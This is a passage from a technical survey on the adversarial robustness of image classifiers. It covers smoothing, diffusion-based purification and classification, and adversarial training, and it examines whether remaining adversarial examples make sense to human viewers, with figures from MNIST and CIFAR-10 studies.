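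These guarantees apply to the smoothed classifier, not to RDC, and they cover only L2 perturbations. An L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 size of 1.74 on CIFAR-10, which is larger than every radius in the table.

The guarantees also don't depend on closeness to the Bayes classifier, because smoothing works with any classifier. In fact, it can move a model away from the Bayes classifier, as it would in the earlier example with a small but precise second feature. If we add noise of standard deviation 0.5 to both features, the second one is no longer precise. The best rule for the noisy data predicts class 1 when

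1.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ > 0,

whereas the Bayes classifier for the clean data gives the second feature 500 times the weight of the first. A majority vote over noisy copies follows the new rule. The distance from the mean of class 1 to the boundary rises from 0.052 to 0.98, while accuracy falls from almost 100% to 84.4%. Smoothing thus produces a classifier close to the first-feature rule, which is r-optimal for these data under L-infinity attacks of size 0.1. A diffusion classifier that gives high noise levels a lot of weight may owe some of its robustness to the same effect.

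### Cleaning the image first

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use purification, in which a generative model cleans the image before an ordinary network labels it. PixelDefend used a model that predicts images pixel by pixel, while Defense-GAN used a generator trained to produce images that a second network could not distinguish from real ones. Athalye and colleagues found that seven defences from 2018, including these two, depended on hidden gradients.

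DiffPure, from 2022, replaced these models with a diffusion model. It adds enough noise to the input to mask the perturbation but not the picture, then removes the noise step by step. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% under L-infinity attacks of 8/255. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports lower figures from later evaluations. Attacks that used the full gradient and averaged over many draws of noise reduced accuracy to 46.84% in one study and 45.83% in another. In a third study, which fixed the random noise and revealed it to the attacker, accuracy fell to 16.8%.

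The right figure depends on what the attacker knows. In practice an attacker can't predict fresh random noise, so 16.8% may be too pessimistic. But Liu and Wei found that averaging gradients over many draws does not fully remove the effect of the noise, so the higher figures partly reflect poorly aimed attacks. They therefore separate genuine robustness, which remains when the noise is fixed, from measured robustness that exists because a good direction of attack is hard to find.

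They also found that purification moved attacked images further from the originals, contrary to the common explanation that it brings them back. On CIFAR-10, purification with a standard diffusion model increased the average L2 distance from the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64. The purified images also looked less like the originals by a standard measure of visual similarity. Most of the change came from the model's own noise, which affected the output about 170 times as much as small differences between inputs did.

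The genuine part comes instead from the model shrinking the differences between similar images. When Liu and Wei fixed the noise, the model moved a group of slightly different versions of an image to a new place, but reduced their average distance from the group's centre from 1.00 to 0.24. A perturbation therefore has much less effect on the network that follows. The model mainly shrinks changes that lead away from natural images and largely preserves those that lead from one natural image to another, so purification can help with adversarial examples that lie outside the data, such as those that Petersen and Zech describe, but much less with those that lie among natural images.

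Even perfect purification would not approximate the Bayes classifier. DiffPure's diffusion model learns how likely an image is, p(x), but does not compare how likely it is under different labels. A discriminative network assigns the label, and nothing in the method brings its predictions closer to the true label probabilities. Chen and colleagues observed that attacks succeeded because some of the perturbation remained after purification and caused the network to misclassify the image, not because DiffPure produced an image of another class. When they replaced the network with a diffusion classifier, accuracy under attack rose from 53.5% to 69.9%.

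RDC combines Bayes' rule with likelihood maximisation, which is a form of purification. Its robustness to L-infinity attacks depends on both, so the 75.7% doesn't measure how robust Bayes' rule is on its own.

### Frozen features and adversarial training

Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, used a diffusion model in a way that takes much less computation. They added noise to an image, passed it through a diffusion model trained without labels, and used the activations of one internal layer as features. They then trained a small classifier on these features and left the diffusion model unchanged. This classifier is discriminative, so it doesn't apply Bayes' rule to image likelihoods.

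On CIFAR-10, they reported up to 56% accuracy under AutoAttack for a classifier that was 73% accurate without an attack. But the same classifier was only 44% accurate under APGD, an improved form of projected gradient descent that is one of the attacks in AutoAttack. If an image counts as robust only when every attack fails, accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than under APGD alone, so random noise or a difference in the test procedure must have distorted at least one of these figures. For three simpler classifiers on the same kind of features, accuracy under AutoAttack was only 4% to 5%.

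Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, repeated the test on another of these classifiers. Its accuracy fell from the 46.0% reported by Yagoda and colleagues to 17.3% when Huang and colleagues averaged gradients over several draws of noise. They also trained a simple classifier on diffusion features with fixed noise, which removes the problem of randomness. This classifier withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but it was not competitive without robust training.

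Another approach uses diffusion models to improve adversarial training rather than to classify images. A diffusion model first generates millions of extra training images. For CIFAR-10, it learns only from the original training set. One convolutional network kept 63.4% accuracy under attack after training with one million generated images, and 67.3% after longer training with 20 million. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robustness takes more examples than accuracy, although the generated images contain no information that wasn't in the original ones.

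Huang and colleagues added a second use, in which the network also learns to imitate the diffusion model's features. The loss becomes

L = L_AT + λL_DRA,

where L_AT is the loss from adversarial training, and L_DRA is low when the network's features for an attacked image are similar to the diffusion model's features for the original with a little noise. They set λ to 1.2. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for L-infinity perturbations of 8/255 on the first two datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

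| Dataset | Generated images only: no attack | Under attack | With imitation: no attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 71.3% | 95.1% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 36.5% | 70.0% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet | 74.4% | 54.3% | 76.3% | 56.4% |

Imitation raised accuracy in every case, though never by much more than 2 points. The gain seems to depend on how the imitated model learned its features. Huang and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to classify noisy images instead of removing the noise. Imitating this network gave 62.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 64.1% for imitating the denoising network and slightly more than 62.6% for no imitation. Similarly, the multi-head model of Chen and colleagues lost all its robustness when trained on labels alone. Learning to remove noise seems to produce more robust features than learning to classify, whether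 or not the classifier then uses Bayes' rule to choose the label.

The 72.0% on CIFAR-10 is lower than the 75.7% reported for RDC, but it is better supported. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop when classifying, because adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes a lot of computation. RDC uses both, whereas an adversarially trained network uses neither, so AutoAttack can follow its exact gradients.

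## Do the remaining adversarial examples make sense to people?

Every trained model described so far still has adversarial examples. If a model were close to the Bayes classifier, and people judged images by the same probabilities, its adversarial examples should look ambiguous to people too. Some evidence from handwritten digits supports this, although part of it is researchers' impressions of their own images. But people could still tell what was in most of the photographs that fooled a leading network in 2024.

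### Size, appearance and labels

Papers on robust models often treat three claims as one: that fooling the model takes a large perturbation, that the perturbed image looks like the other class, and that people would change their own label for it. Researchers can measure the size of a perturbation without human viewers, although an attack may miss the smallest one that fools the model. To show that the images look like the other class, they need to show a random selection to viewers who don't know which label the model chose, because people see a 9 in a smudged 4 more easily when they expect one. To show that labels change, they need several people to label the images without knowing the original class. Those people also need to label the unperturbed versions, since some images are hard to read even without a perturbation.

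A large perturbation can be meaningless to people. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same L2 norm was invisible.

The theory behind the defence also predicts how people should respond. In the example with two bell curves on a line, an input at 2 has to move by 2 to reach the Bayes classifier's decision boundary, where the two classes are equally likely. If people's answers followed the same probabilities, they would split evenly at that point, and the input would have to move by 2.42 before 70% of them chose the other class. So people should disagree about the smallest adversarial examples of a good approximation, and most should assign slightly larger ones to the other class.

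### The pictures from ABS

Schott and colleagues would consider MNIST solved once a model was at least 99% accurate and its adversarial examples looked as if they could belong to either class. To compare models, they took one random image of each digit and showed it with the smallest L2 perturbation that had fooled each model.

The changes that fooled ordinary networks were almost invisible. Some of the adversarial examples for the nearest-neighbour classifier were blends of two digits. Fooling the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues took clearly visible changes, but these made little sense as parts of a digit. The adversarial examples for ABS were often close to where a person would place the boundary between two digits.

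These descriptions are Schott and colleagues' own and aren't based on a test in which other people labelled the images. They also gave no count of the ABS adversarial examples that were meaningful, writing variously that "most" or "many" were, or that they "often" were. The figure is therefore evidence of how a small number of images look, but it can't show that people would change their labels. It does show that adversarial examples with perturbations of similar size can look different. The median perturbation was 1.5 for the nearest-neighbour classifier and 1.4 for the adversarially trained network, yet only the nearest-neighbour classifier's adversarial examples looked like blends of digits.

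The design of ABS helps explain why people can make sense of the perturbations that fool it. An attacker who follows the gradient adds the difference between two reconstructions. When the attacker is turning a 4 into a 9, that difference is mainly a grey stroke across the open top of the 4. Nearest-neighbour classifiers behave similarly, with stored images in place of reconstructions. Any classifier that compares an input with realistic digits should also have readable perturbations, even if it estimates the class distributions poorly.

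Schott and colleagues also adjusted images of random pixels to try to raise each model's probability for the digit 1 to at least 90%. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks reached this confidence on images that nobody would recognise as a digit, but ABS did not. Its modified softmax partly explains this, but the same softmax did not help ordinary networks, so the separate model of each digit must matter too.

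### Images on which models disagree

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) did use human judges. They made images that two models confidently assign to different classes, so at least one model must be wrong, and then asked people what they saw. Unlike an ordinary attack, this method doesn't assume that a small perturbation preserves the true class.

To make model A see a 3 and model B see a 7, they started from random noise and followed the gradient of a score based on

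min { p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3) },

where p_A(3) is the probability that A gives to the presence of a 3. The score is high only if each model is confident of its own digit and rejects the other's.

The first experiment compared nine MNIST models. Thirty participants rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary test digits, giving each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of being present. Golan and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each model's probabilities and each participant's. ABS had the highest average correlation, followed by a kernel density model (similar to a smoothed version of nearest neighbours), a network that classifies by how well it can reconstruct the image, and a network adversarially trained against L2 perturbations. The other five models, all discriminative, did significantly worse.

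When an image was made so that ABS and a discriminative model would classify it differently, people almost always saw the digit that ABS chose. People usually saw no digit at all in images made to divide two discriminative models. ABS has a separate network for each digit, which might have explained why it matched people better, but giving a discriminative model ten separate networks did not bring its answers closer to people's.

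The second experiment compared seven CIFAR-10 models, using 60 participants in two groups. ABS does not work well on photographs, so Golan and colleagues used a joint energy model instead. This is an ordinary classification network that also learns to give real images a high likelihood. Before labelling an image, it adjusts it to raise its likelihood, much as the Robust Diffusion Classifier does. The joint energy model predicted people's answers best overall, followed by two adversarially trained networks. The joint energy model's network did worse than all three when it had neither the likelihood training nor the adjustment. The kernel density model came last, though it had been second on digits.

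No model predicted a participant's answers as well as the average of the other participants' answers did, and the difference was statistically significant in both experiments. The leading models were also not the best at predicting answers to ordinary images. ABS was worse than the discriminative models at predicting people's answers to normal test digits.

These results are better evidence than displayed pictures, but they concern a different kind of image. Golan and colleagues started from noise and put no limit on the change, so they tested how models classify unfamiliar images. They did not test whether the smallest change that fools ABS on a real digit also makes people disagree about which digit it is.

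### Shape and shared mistakes

*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) compared people with three models that generate images from text. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, and Parti builds an image piece by piece. To use them as classifiers, the researchers scored how well an image fitted the description "a bad photo of a dog", then did the same with the name of every other class in place of "dog". The human answers came from 90 people, who had judged sketches, silhouettes, blurred pictures and other distorted images in 85,120 trials.

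One measure is shape bias. Some of the pictures have the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a dog with the surface of a clock. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. People averaged 96%.

Another measure is error consistency, which measures how much two observers' mistakes fall on the same images beyond what chance would produce. If both are right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of images. Error consistency is the excess over this chance rate divided by the largest possible excess, 18%. If they are both right or both wrong on 91% of images, it is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) reports that, on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, error consistency with people rose from 0.07 for a network with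 a shape bias of 21% to 0.20 for one with 81%.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on distorted images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| Discriminative network with 22 billion parameters | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
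| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

Imagen's mistakes were more like people's than any other model's were, although people still agreed with one another considerably more. The last two rows suggest that most of the shape bias comes from training on noisy images. Jaini and colleagues trained an ordinary discriminative network on images with the kind of noise that diffusion models learn to remove. When they also added noise in testing, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its error consistency fell. A model can therefore gain most of the shape bias without learning how images are distributed or making the same mistakes as people.

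None of these measures involves an attacker who chooses the blur or noise to fool a particular model, so the tests sample ordinary points in the space of images. The copy of the Bayes classifier that mislabels very narrow strips would agree with people on almost every such sample and still have adversarial examples next to every input. Diffusion classifiers illustrate the difference between these tests and an attack. The one that Chen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 lost more than half its accuracy under small L-infinity perturbations.

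### Readable perturbations from adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks don't model the data, but they can also have adversarial examples that people can interpret. Tramèr and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tsipras and colleagues used a network that withstood only very small L-infinity perturbations. With it, they constructed perturbations of 32/255 that gradually turned one CIFAR-10 class into another. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Gaziv and colleagues that attacks on a network fooled people more easily if the network had first been made robust. According to earlier work by Elsayed and colleagues, attacks on ordinary networks can fool people only when they have little time to look.

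The human judgements fit this explanation about as well as the generative one. On the CIFAR-10 images that Golan and colleagues designed to make the models disagree, the joint energy model did not predict people's answers significantly better than the adversarially trained networks did. Its overall lead came from ordinary photographs. In Jaini and colleagues' data, adversarial training against L2 perturbations of size 3 raised a ResNet-50's error consistency with people from 0.18 to 0.24, slightly above Parti's 0.23.

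On digits, the success of adversarial training depended on the type of perturbation used. The L2-trained network was among the better models in Golan and colleagues' first experiment, and some of the images made with it had traces of recognisable digits. The L-infinity-trained network did significantly worse than ABS, which agrees with Schott and colleagues' impression of its adversarial examples. ABS did better than both networks, so the case for generative models is stronger on digits than on photographs.

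Readable perturbations can even be evidence that a classifier is far from the Bayes classifier, as the earlier example with a small but precise second feature shows. A person who can see only the first feature would not notice the shortest attacks on the Bayes classifier. To fool the rule that uses only the first feature, an attack must move an input to the point where the person is also undecided. This rule therefore has the readable adversarial examples, although it is wrong far more often than the Bayes classifier. Adversarial training favours such rules because it penalises reliance on features that a small perturbation can reverse.

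### When people change their label and the model does not

A model can also fail by keeping its label when the true class has changed. Tramèr and colleagues call such inputs invariance adversarial examples. If h(x) is the label that people give to x, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ within the size limit such that

f(x + δ) = f(x) = h(x), but h(x + δ) is a different class.

Astuteness treats this as a success, because the model withstood the perturbation.

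Let s(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people see another class. A model that withstands every perturbation up to some size above s(x) must misclassify at least one image near x. A model that withstands only smaller perturbations may change its label after a larger change that means nothing to people, like the noise on the goldfinch. A distance that ranked every image of the same class closer than any image of another class would avoid both problems, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that finding one is as hard as solving the whole classification problem, because a nearest-neighbour classifier that used it would never be wrong.

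The researchers made their examples from MNIST without using any model. For each test digit, they slightly shifted and rotated training images of other digits and picked the one closest to the test digit. They then changed the test digit to look more like that image, keeping the change within the size limit. For L0 attacks, they grouped the changed pixels into clusters and tried to leave some clusters out. One of them also edited 50 digits by hand.

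Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, about 26 pixels | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Tests on MNIST usually allow perturbations of up to 0.3, which is enough to turn at least a fifth of the digits into another digit. Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often each model agreed with people's new labels on the automatically generated examples that succeeded.

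| Model | L0 | L-infinity 0.3 | L-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The columns cover only about 55, 21 and 37 images, so small differences mean little. But the ordinary network agreed with people most often in every column, and both versions of ABS did clearly worse. ABS also has the opposite problem, since ordinary attacks with L-infinity perturbations of 0.3 reduce its accuracy to 8%. Because it is too sensitive to some changes and not sensitive enough to others, its decision boundary can't closely match the one people use, even if its smallest L2 adversarial examples make sense to them.

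Binary ABS looked especially robust to L0 perturbations, because fooling it took a median of about 36 changed pixels. But for more than half of the digits, changing about 26 pixels was enough to change the label people gave. Some of the model's measured robustness must therefore come from keeping the same label when people would change theirs.

A certificate does not protect against this error, because even a correct proof of robustness assumes that the original label still applies. One MNIST network was proven to be at least 87% accurate under L-infinity perturbations of 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples of that size, including those that had not changed people's labels, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-made examples.

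Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks against L-infinity perturbations of different sizes, and agreement with people fell as the size grew. Shifting and rotating the training images helped, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

They give an artificial example to explain how such networks can be accurate. A simplified version has two features and labels of +1 and −1. The first feature, which people use to classify, is always half the label, +0.5 or −0.5. The second is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time in the dataset, but rarely more often than chance elsewhere. Under L-infinity perturbations of 0.9, a rule that uses the second feature has an astuteness of 95%, and a rule that uses the first has an astuteness of zero. The r-optimal classifier at this radius therefore uses the second feature and ignores the one people use.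 They suggest that MNIST contains features like this. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good and very robust sign of an 8 in that dataset, but probably not in handwriting generally.

Copying the Bayes classifier would not necessarily prevent the error. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinite supply of them might not include these altered images. The Bayes classifier can give any label to an image that the MNIST distribution would never produce, including a label that people would reject.

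### Photographs that people misread

Altered images of this kind also appear in standard tests on photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network adversarially on 500 million images, most of them generated by a diffusion model. It kept 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with L-infinity perturbations of 8/255, the best result at the time. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong, and the three people later labelled the originals.

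Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. They called an invalid image deceptive if most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

| Result | Images | Share of the 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 7,371 | 74% |
| Network wrong, image valid | 1,902 | 19% |
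| Network wrong, image deceptive | about 280 | 3% |
| Network wrong, image invalid in another way | about 440 | 4% |

Only about one in nine of the successful attacks made most people see the class the network predicted, and 72% left an image that still counted as valid. Most of the remaining adversarial examples therefore did not make sense to people, even for a highly robust network. In 2018, Suggala and colleagues considered it unclear whether perturbations of the usual size could change the true class of a photograph. These results suggest that they can for a small share of CIFAR-10 images.

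On average, the three people correctly labelled 64% of the 2,629 attacked images. If they would also have correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues treat this as an estimate of the highest score a model with human-level robustness could achieve. It agrees with their forecast, based on the performance of many smaller networks, that accuracy will level off near 90% however much computing power is available.

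The estimate is rough. All three people belonged to the research team, and nobody checked the assumption that people would read the other 7,371 images correctly. If people misread 5% of those, the ceiling would drop from 90.46% to about 87%. Some of the human errors also have causes other than the attack. People's accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the originals, so they must have misread between 11% and 15% of the originals, which are only 32 pixels wide. Those errors account for 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points between the 90.46% ceiling and a perfect score.

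When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images from the test, the network's accuracy rose to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy rose to 96.46%. The invalid images therefore explain some of the network's errors, but a gap of 17 points remains on images that people can usually classify correctly.
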